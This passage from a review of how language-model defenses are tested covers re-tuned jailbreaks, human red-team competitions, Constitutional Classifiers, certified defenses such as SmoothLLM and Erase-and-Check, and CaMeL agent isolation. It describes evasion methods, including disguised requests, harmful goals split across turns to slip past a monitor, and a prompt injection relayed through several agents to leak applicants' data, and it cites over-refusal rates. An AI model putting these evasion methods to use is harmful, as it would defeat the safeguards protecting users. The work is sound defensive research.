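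Circuit Breakers also works on internal states, training the model to divert those that lead to harmful output so that the output breaks down. Besides the re-attack by Nasr and colleagues, Derya and Sunar cite one by Schwinn and Geisler, who succeeded every time on both released models after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. That attack alters the numerical vectors that represent the input, which only someone running the model themselves can do. Nasr and colleagues changed only the text and also reached a 100% success rate, so the defense fails even against attackers without that access.

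### When re-tuning reverses a ranking

So far, re-tuned attacks have mostly shown that defenses are weaker than they seemed, but they can also change which of two defenses looks better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of using the same pairs of prompts to train a model to treat an adversarial prompt like the plain request inside it.

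Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the output. It trains the model to respond to the adversarial prompt with the text that the original model gave for the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on internal states. For a plain prompt p and its adversarial version p′, it minimizes

L = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h(p′)[ℓ, t] − h₀(p)[ℓ, t]‖²

where h is the internal state of the model in training, h₀ that of the original model, ℓ the layer, and t a token that both prompts share at the end. Usually there are only about six such tokens, all of them formatting markers just before the answer.

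On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT was clearly better than ACT against stored prompt injections, which succeeded on 4.4% of tests with BCT and 29.6% with ACT. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time with BCT and 37.0% with ACT. The stored and trained attacks were tested on different benchmarks, so the two defenses can be compared within each benchmark, but not across them. Without a defense, the trained attackers succeeded almost every time, so even against these attackers ACT lowered the success rate by about 60 points and BCT by about 40.

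A developer who had tested only with stored attacks would have chosen BCT. The reversal suggests that BCT's protection was more specific to the injections used in training and testing, while ACT's also applied to new ones. Results on the four other models support this only in part. ACT did better against the trained attackers on three of them, though neither defense worked well on one of those, Gemma-4-E4B. On the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, BCT was more robust, but the model also became worse at its ordinary tasks.

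In similar tests with jailbreaks, the trained attackers' success rate fell to nearly zero against ACT on three of the five models. An attacker that learns from its successes may learn little if it almost never succeeds, so a rate near zero could partly reflect a failure to train the attacker. Shah and colleagues also found that ACT lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by a few points. But MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

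### More attempts or better ones

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the target's responses. In each of their benchmark's 21 scenarios, a language model attacks an agent, reads its response, and changes its approach, for up to 15 rounds. The agent doesn't remember earlier rounds. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds.

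Adaptation may not account for the whole increase. An attacker who makes 15 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 14% of the time without any learning, which is in the middle of the reported range. Real attempts aren't independent, and some of the first-round rates were below 1%, so adaptation may well have helped. To find out how much, an experimenter would need a comparison group that makes 15 attempts without seeing the responses.

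Other results from *Adaptive Adversaries* are easier to interpret. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them alone, so a defense that withstands one strong attacker may still fall to another. Averages also hid large differences. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and only 7% against GPT-5.4.

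### Why the stored attacks had failed

A successful re-attack refutes a claim that a defense is robust, but it doesn't explain why the defense did well at first. In these studies, stored attacks had success rates near zero for different reasons. GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard injection on its own, PIGuard deleted sentences that sounded like commands, and MELON detected actions that the user hadn't asked for. Spotlighting's low rate came from the training of the underlying model. Re-tuned attacks succeeded much more often against all of them, but nobody could have worked out from those success rates alone which explanation applied to which defense.

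Additional checks explained the results. Running the same search without Spotlighting separated its contribution from the model's. Reading the successful injections showed what PIGuard had been detecting, and varying what the attacker knew showed what MELON depended on. Most of these checks take little extra work once the attack exists. A tester who publishes only a final success rate leaves out much of what the re-attack could reveal.

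A failed re-attack is even more ambiguous. If Derya and Sunar had stopped after their first version, they would have reported that an adaptive attack with full access to JBShield succeeded only 6.1% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defense robust and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how serious the attempt was, which attackers can help show by demonstrating that their method breaks the undefended system and other defenses of the same kind.

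### How strong an attacker to assume

The main objection to this research is that its attackers are unrealistic. Few criminals would train a language model for each target, and a company would probably notice someone sending hundreds of failed attacks. Nasr and colleagues also gave their search the filters' confidence scores, which a deployed product wouldn't normally reveal.

They reply that they wanted to know whether the defenses work at all, not how hard each one is to break, and that security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the system's design.

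In their own data, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110 for each combination of model and defense, counting only the scenarios where the search succeeded. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which a patient person could send by hand. The attackers in Ma and colleagues' study had less information and a smaller budget, and they still got past PIGuard in more than a quarter of cases on GPT-4o-mini.

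But the weaker attacker did much worse on other models. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 4.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Some defenses also made attackers work harder, with extra queries needed against MetaSecAlign and extra search steps against RTV. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Counting queries is a crude way to measure the attacker's effort, though. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out that attacks with the same number of queries can differ by orders of magnitude in computation. One query might reuse a saved text, while another might be sent only after a large model has generated a long chain of reasoning about what to try next. They propose reporting the total number of arithmetic operations instead, so that readers can judge whether an attack would be worth the computation to the attacker.

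## Human testers and systems in use

People who attack a language model by hand are adaptive attackers. They read a refusal, guess what caused it and try something else, without needing gradients or a fixed search procedure. They can also switch to a different kind of attack, whereas GCG can only look for another suffix.

When human testers fail to break a defense, how much that shows depends on their time, pay and knowledge of the defense. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate per attempt is very probably below 0.3%. Attempts by people aren't independent, though, because one tester may repeat a mistaken idea a thousand times and the next may have a better one. Testers also stop when they run out of time or have earned the prize, and those who don't know how a defense works may never try its weak point.

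### Conversations that automated attacks missed

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers a chat window and 30 minutes for each harmful behavior. Up to three people could independently try each of 240 HarmBench behaviors. An attempt counted as a success only if both a human reviewer and a language model confirmed it. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, with HarmBench's default settings. These attacks sent a single message, while the human testers could continue the conversation.

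The four defenses tested were all built on the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RR, the training method used in Circuit Breakers, and CYGNET, a closed model from Gray Swan AI, both work on the model's internal states. LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal states, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of behaviors on which an attack succeeded.

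| Defense | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| CYGNET | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers, so they are not strictly comparable with the human rate. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense, and about 92% of them took more than one message. Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful multi-turn conversations, with sensitive material removed.

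Besides ingenuity, the human testers had the advantages of using many messages, adjusting the randomness of the model's answers, and handing a behavior to a colleague. Nobody had adapted the automated attacks to the defenses, either. For these reasons, Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. The comparison also didn't include an undefended model, so retained gain can't be calculated from it. But it does show that low success rates for automated attacks were a poor guide to how these defenses would do in conversation. CYGNET, for example, did better than RR against automated attacks and worse against people.

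Human testers also attacked RMU, a method that trains a model to forget hazardous biology. They recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the automated attacks combined, although the testers had 240 hours in total and no time limit per question. The training apparently left much of the knowledge in the model and only made it harder to reach.

### A separate model that checks the conversation

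Anthropic has run several long human tests of Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that work alongside the one answering the user. One checks the user's input. The other scores the answer as the main model writes it and stops the answer if it looks too harmful. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

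Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The testers knew the system's general design and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

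The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so over-refusal could explain much of this resistance. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts on different versions of the system. Claude with only its usual safety training gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Over-refusal could explain this fall, but a distribution-shift artifact cannot, because the testers had written the prompts against the guarded system. An improved version, which refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, did even better on the same prompts, but nobody had written them to attack that version.

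Sharma and colleagues also trained a more practical system that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. On automatically generated jailbreaks, it reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public demo on chemical weapons that February. In one week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For the first five days, nobody got past all eight questions. Four people did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

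The two programs took roughly similar amounts of effort, but only the second produced a universal jailbreak. Its participants could check their answers with an automatic grader, while those in the first program mostly got one round of feedback and one retry. Real attackers would get even less help, since they would have to verify dangerous instructions themselves. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo, although it could update them in normal use.

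The software developer Simon Willison criticized the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that someone without expertise needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This supports counting universal jailbreaks for this kind of harm, though real steps aren't independent and attackers may already know some of the answers. That count is the wrong measure for harms that need only one answer.

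### The successor, and how much one discovery proves

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could evade the first design by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked harmful alone. The researchers replaced the separate checks with an "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question. To save computation, they then added a less demanding classifier that screens conversations first and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final version, this first check uses Claude's internal states.

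The table compares the systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities testers found. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
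| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to computation. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 2025 system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. Refusals fell by about a third relative to the rebuilt first design in the table.

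The final system may well be the most robust, but a single discovery is too little evidence to establish that. If the first and final systems were equally easy to break per query, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the final one about 15% of the time. The ranking is also uncertain because Cunningham and colleagues changed the prizes, half of the questions and the guarded model between tests.

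The choice of testers matters too. The paid program found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but outside experts later found some using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version's clean record may also depend on who has attacked it so far.

### Public competitions on attacking agents

Companies can reach many more attackers by holding an open competition. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants competed for $40,000 by hiding prompt injections in e-mails, code and web pages. This competition compared models, whereas the one that Nasr and colleagues ran compared defenses added to models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer hid the attack from the user.

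Of about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because success also required concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the most robust models did so in 1% to 3%.

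The models also differed in coverage, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Participants beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds but Opus in only 13, or 35%. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have beaten Opus in about 80% of scenarios. The successes were evidently concentrated in certain scenarios, perhaps partly because participants reused what worked.

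Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that beat Opus succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Opus. A developer who replays attacks collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost perfect. Many attacks also failed when replayed on the model they originally beat, so some failures in any replay are due to chance rather than a defense.

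*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger competition, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper's overall success rate of 12.7% is higher because it is measured by user session. By that measure, instructions planted in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct requests 5.7%. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behavior.

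Neither competition measures how often real attacks succeed. Participants in the 2026 competition could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, information that real attackers often lack. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it, which makes uneven attention a less likely explanation for the differences between models. But nobody can calculate how much each model's safety training contributed without a version of the model that lacks it.

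### What observation of live systems adds

Real attackers may spend months on a target, and they choose their own goals. Companies that monitor their products can see attacks that no test designer thought of. They can also measure false alarms on real requests, as Cunningham and colleagues did by running their final classifier on a month of traffic.

Missed attacks are much harder to count. If attackers make N attempts, a share S of them succeed, and monitoring detects a share d of those successes, the company sees only N × S × d incidents. A low count could mean that the defense works, that few people attacked, or that monitoring missed most of the successes. The company usually doesn't know N or d, and it has no undefended version facing the same attackers to compare with.

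*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how incomplete such counts can be. Claude assessed each conversation after responding, and from June 2026 this revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, but this isn't the share of all misuse it catches, since both methods may miss the same conversations.

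The number of blocked requests is also a poor measure of attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the new model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Two months later, the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Because that drop came from a rule change, it is not evidence that fewer people were trying to misuse the model.

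Public data on live attacks is also scarce, and a single incident can dominate the discussion. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak. Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially narrow and non-universal, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as one filter tuned to the reported technique. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* adds that the filter rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Testing the filter on that one technique would only be a stored-attack test.

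### Raising the cost of an attack

To show that a defense makes an attack harder, testers need to measure how much effort informed attackers put in with and without it, and what they achieve.

LAT and CYGNET looked strong on automated benchmarks, but in Li and colleagues' study people broke them on most behaviors, usually within about 15 minutes. There is better evidence that Constitutional Classifiers are harder to break. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks for the rebuilt first design, and 100 hours to find the only one for the exchange classifier. These hours are self-reported, and finding a universal jailbreak is harder than getting a single harmful answer, so they can't be compared directly with the times in Li and colleagues' study.

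Sharma and colleagues also found that none of the successful attacks on their prototype used well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models. Testers mostly succeeded by making the questions sound innocent or by using very long answers to gain points from the grader. Some of the disguises that fooled the first design also made the model less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively.

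These results suggest that the classifiers make attacks slower to find and sometimes less useful, even when they don't stop them. The size of the delay is unknown because neither study reports how long the same testers would have needed to find a universal jailbreak for an unguarded Claude.

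## Proofs and the conditions they rest on

Re-attacking a system gives only a lower bound on how often the best attack succeeds, because a better attack than those tried may still exist. A certificate gives an upper bound for every attack that meets a stated condition, and therefore a minimum for the retained gain against those attacks. The certificate's value depends mainly on whether real attackers have to meet that condition.

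### Every attack within a distance

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard form of randomized smoothing for images. The method turns an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

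Here σ is the strength of the noise. Suppose that f gives the most common answer on a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and no other answer on more than a share p_B. Then no change to the image smaller than R can alter g's answer, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual color values. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With only two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

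For example, if σ is 0.5 and f gives the same answer on 97.7% of noisy copies, then Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and R is about 1. An attacker could stay within that radius by changing one pixel by the full 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

The proof works because an attack only moves the center of the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share of correct answers can fall. For the worst possible f, a change δ reduces the share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.5 could reduce it from 97.7% to 84.1% at worst, so the correct answer would still win the vote. The share can't fall to one half unless the change is at least size 1.

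This argument requires no assumptions about f, what the attacker knows, or how the attacker found the change. Only p_A has to be measured, and Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance of error.

The guarantee covers only small changes and comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, and within a radius of 3 for 12%. The noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one used at radius 3. The attacks on image defenses could usually change every color value by up to 0.031. On a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by that much moves the image a distance of about 12 from the original, or 24 times the radius of 0.5.

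Text has no obvious equivalent of this distance. One changed word can reverse the meaning of a request, and attackers don't need to keep their changes small or inconspicuous, so developers who wanted proofs for language models had to choose a different condition.

### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

SmoothLLM makes N noisy copies of a prompt by changing a random q% of the characters in each, then gets the model's answer to every copy. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns one of the answers with the majority label.

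The proof requires the attack to be what *SmoothLLM* calls k-unstable. Let G be the harmful request and S a suffix that makes the model comply. The suffix is k-unstable if, for every altered version S′ of the same length,

the attack with S′ fails if and only if S′ differs from S in at least k characters

Let r be the probability that one randomly altered copy contains enough changes to break the attack. The probability that the whole defense succeeds is then the chance that at least half the copies fail to produce a jailbreak:

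P(defense succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) · rᵗ · (1 − r)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With ten copies, the defense succeeds 99.4% of the time if r, the chance that a copy is harmless, is 0.8, but only 3.3% of the time if r is 0.2. For Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters would alter 16, about nine of them in the suffix. If five changes to the suffix were enough to break the attack, most copies would be harmless.

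The mathematics is correct, but the proof depends on an assumption about the attack. Randomized smoothing uses p_A, a measured property of the classifier, whereas SmoothLLM uses k, a property of the attack, which the attacker chooses. The developers call k-instability a simplifying assumption and based it on their observation that existing GCG suffixes stop working after a few changes. The searches that produced those suffixes did not favor ones that survive changes. The proof therefore explains SmoothLLM's large apparent gain against fragile attacks, but it sets no minimum for the retained gain, because its condition excludes an attacker who searches for suffixes that survive random changes.

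The developers tried an adaptive attack. They ran GCG against a simplified version of the defense that has usable gradients, then tested the resulting suffixes on the real one. These suffixes did no better than ones fitted to an undefended model, but as with the image defenses, this may only mean that the attack was poor.

SmoothLLM also helped against PAIR, whose fluent jailbreaks have no suffix, but much less consistently. PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. SmoothLLM also calls the model N times per prompt, once for each altered copy, and makes the model somewhat less capable. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

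### How many votes a guarantee needs

Any guarantee based on voting also needs enough votes. A defense sees only N of the possible copies, so it has to infer from these whether a majority of all possible copies would be safe. If all N votes agree, the lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true share is

(0.05/2)^(1/N)

This lower bound is 0.478 for five copies, 0.541 for six and 0.590 for seven, so establishing a majority at the 5% level takes at least six unanimous votes. Cohen and colleagues used a one-sided bound, which does not halve the 5% and would need only five. With ten copies, the two-sided test allows at most one dissenting vote.

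Even a successful vote may establish little. In randomized smoothing, six unanimous votes would certify a radius of only about 0.1σ at this confidence level. Certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies that all agree. Language model defenses usually use about ten, because the model has to write an answer for each copy. Their votes can show that most altered versions of one prompt are safe, but not that the system would resist other prompts.

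### Erase-and-Check and visible harm

Erase-and-Check (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, 2023) works with any filter H that labels text as harmful or safe, and makes no assumption about fragility. It applies H to the full prompt, then to the prompt with its last token removed, its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If H flags any version as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

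Now suppose an attacker adds a suffix s of at most d tokens to a harmful request P. One of the shortened versions is exactly P, so the system rejects P + s whenever H would have flagged P alone. Averaged over a collection of harmful requests, for every suffix s of at most d tokens,

P(Erase-and-Check rejects P + s) ≥ P(H flags P)

The inequality holds even if the attacker knows everything about the filter and can search indefinitely. Kumar and colleagues also showed that the erasing step matters. They adapted GCG to attack one of their filters directly, and with 20-token suffixes, every harmful prompt got past the filter when it ran without erasing. The same filter had flagged all 120 requests without suffixes, so with full erasing it was certain to catch every one of those prompts. The method therefore has a large retained gain when its condition holds.

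The certified detection rate is therefore H's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier built on DistilBERT. Both figures come from AdvBench, whose requests are blunt. The classifier had also been trained on 400 other requests from the same collection. If an attacker rewrites the request as a story or a professional question, there is no plain request left to uncover, and the guarantee depends on how well H detects the rewritten version.

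The theorem also doesn't cover harmless prompts, and each additional check can cause another false alarm, so the false-alarm rate has to be reported with the certificate. Kumar and colleagues report that one of their two versions accepted about 97% of 520 safe prompts and the other about 98% of 120, all written by ChatGPT.

Covering attacks other than suffixes quickly becomes impractical. If the attacker may scatter tokens anywhere in the prompt, the method has to check versions of the prompt with every possible combination of tokens removed. With the fast classifier, the average time per safe prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six. Checking only a random sample of the versions is much faster but provides no certificate.

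### An audit with attacks outside the conditions

In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested what happens when attacks don't meet these conditions (*Breaking the Assumptions*). They identified the assumption behind each of six defenses, predicted how the defense would fail if the assumption were false, and fixed the predictions before inspecting the data. They then ran the defenses on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, producing 13,800 records.

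For the main test, they collected 100 semantic jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and added some of their own. Besides SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check and an early perplexity filter, they tested two methods that rewrite the prompt several times and take a vote. Semantic Smoothing, from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), uses changes such as paraphrasing and summarizing. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded. The averages for the other four models are calculated from each model's published results.

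| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Other four models, mean | All six models, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 13.33 |
| SmoothLLM | 38.0 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 15.17 |
| Erase-and-Check | 20.0 | 43.0 | 4.0 | 13.16 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 10.66 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32.0 | 62.5 | 0.4 | 16.00 |
| Perplexity filter | 11.0 | 52.0 | 1.6 | 11.53 |

No defense came close to stopping these attacks on both Phi-4 and Granite. For SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, we would expect this from their assumptions. A role-play scenario still makes sense after a few spelling errors, and the harmful intent isn't confined to the end of the text. Removing 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt before checking it left Erase-and-Check's overall success rate at exactly 13.16%. Rewriting a prompt while preserving its meaning is also poorly suited to stopping attacks that work through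 that meaning.

These results show that the theorems' conditions exclude a common type of attack. They do not refute the theorems, because the attacks are outside those conditions. The prompts were stored attacks, so an adaptive attacker might have done considerably better.

### What the audit's averages can bear

The small differences between the averages are less informative than they seem, because four of the six models refused every jailbreak without a defense, so no defense could have improved them. The averages therefore depend mostly on Phi-4 and Granite. On those two models combined, Erase-and-Check reduced successes from 80 out of 200 to 63, a drop that could be due to chance. Even that drop doesn't show up in the average over all six models, because success rates rose on three of the other four.

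As published, Erase-and-Check either rejects a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it can't make a model more likely to comply. Yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 0% to 4% on Gemma 4. The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, but the success rate rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 and fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 of these records, which might explain the decrease but not the increase. Random variation in the models' answers, inconsistent judging or a difference in set-up probably caused part of the changes.

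This matters for the audit's most striking claim, that SmoothLLM harmed Phi-4 by raising the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. Taken alone, the difference has a p-value of about 0.03. But the table has 30 combinations of model and defense, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. If no defense had any effect, we would still expect one or two differences this unusual among 30 independent tests. Changes of up to 11 percentage points also appeared where the defense could not have caused them.

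Harm is still plausible. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters make a request look unlike the ones the model learned to refuse. Splitting words into unusual tokens had a similar effect in the early experiments on retokenization. Voting could also contribute, because if a model complies with 70% of the altered copies of a prompt, a majority vote among ten copies favors the attacker about 85% of the time. Repeating the test on Phi-4 with more prompts and different amounts of noise would be an easy way to settle the matter.

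Self-Denoised Smoothing produced the largest change in the table, halving the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28%. This difference would remain statistically significant after a correction for 30 comparisons. Pratap and colleagues regard the method as adding noise, since attack success on Phi-4 rose by 12 points. They may be right, but their prediction that outcomes would follow the underlying model does not explain such a large improvement on Granite.

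The audit's records for Erase-and-Check also appear to conflict with the defense's published rule, which rejects a prompt if any shortened version of it is unsafe. The audit counts 91 successful jailbreaks as missed even though every shortened version was unsafe. Either "unsafe" has a different meaning here or the audit ran a different version of the defense, so its Erase-and-Check results need to be checked against the original code.

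### A monitor that waits for a signal

The audit's sixth defense watches a whole conversation. Attackers can divide a harmful goal into several innocent-looking questions, so the monitor adds up evidence after each turn. If ℓᵢ is the evidence of harm in turn i, the running total is

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), starting from G₀ = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Under a given limit on false alarms, this rule keeps the worst-case delay close to the shortest possible. But the proof holds only if ℓᵢ is negative on average in harmless conversations and positive on average once an attack begins. If every question in the attack looks harmless, the total keeps returning to zero.

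Pratap and colleagues tested the monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations. The jailbreak succeeded in 2,526 of them, and the monitor missed 2,220 of those, or 87.9%. The four-turn attacks also succeeded on every model that had refused all the single-turn jailbreaks, at rates from 5.0% on OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% on DeepSeek-R1.

The result counts less against the monitor as originally published, because its developers had not specified how to add up the evidence and Pratap and colleagues chose the rule themselves. They also pooled results from two ways of scoring each turn, one based on keywords and one on a language model. The reported false-alarm rate of 15.1% is also hard to interpret. It covers conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, but these seem to have been failed attacks, and an alarm during a failed attack is not a mistake. The same conversations were not tested without the monitor,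 so how much it helps is unknown.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Some defenses against prompt injection offer guarantees that don't depend on how an attack is worded. They leave the model unchanged and put ordinary program code between it and its tools.

Debenedetti, Carlini, Tramèr and others introduced CaMeL in 2025. It uses two language models, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how they divide the work. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request without seeing any outside material. A quarantined model reads the outside material but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security policies before every tool call.

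Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and e-mail a summary to a colleague. Text hidden in the notes could corrupt the summary, but it can't add another e-mail to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the notes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. Outside data may influence which planned branch the program takes, but it can't create new branches. The policies instead guard against outside data changing the details of a planned action, such as the recipient's address.

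CaMeL doesn't try to prevent misleading summaries, and its guarantee doesn't hold if users paste an attacker's text into their own request. Its developers also demonstrated two side channels, through which a program's behavior can leak private information.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap in systems of several agents, where each agent can meet its own guarantee while the system as a whole does not. They asked a system of three CaMeL agents to summarize job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then included it in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted user request and e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

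An average success rate would barely have shown this gap. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with a new version that keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data separate when agents communicate. The last two rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without security policies, so the results apply only to the guarantee about planned actions.

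### Permissions that can only shrink

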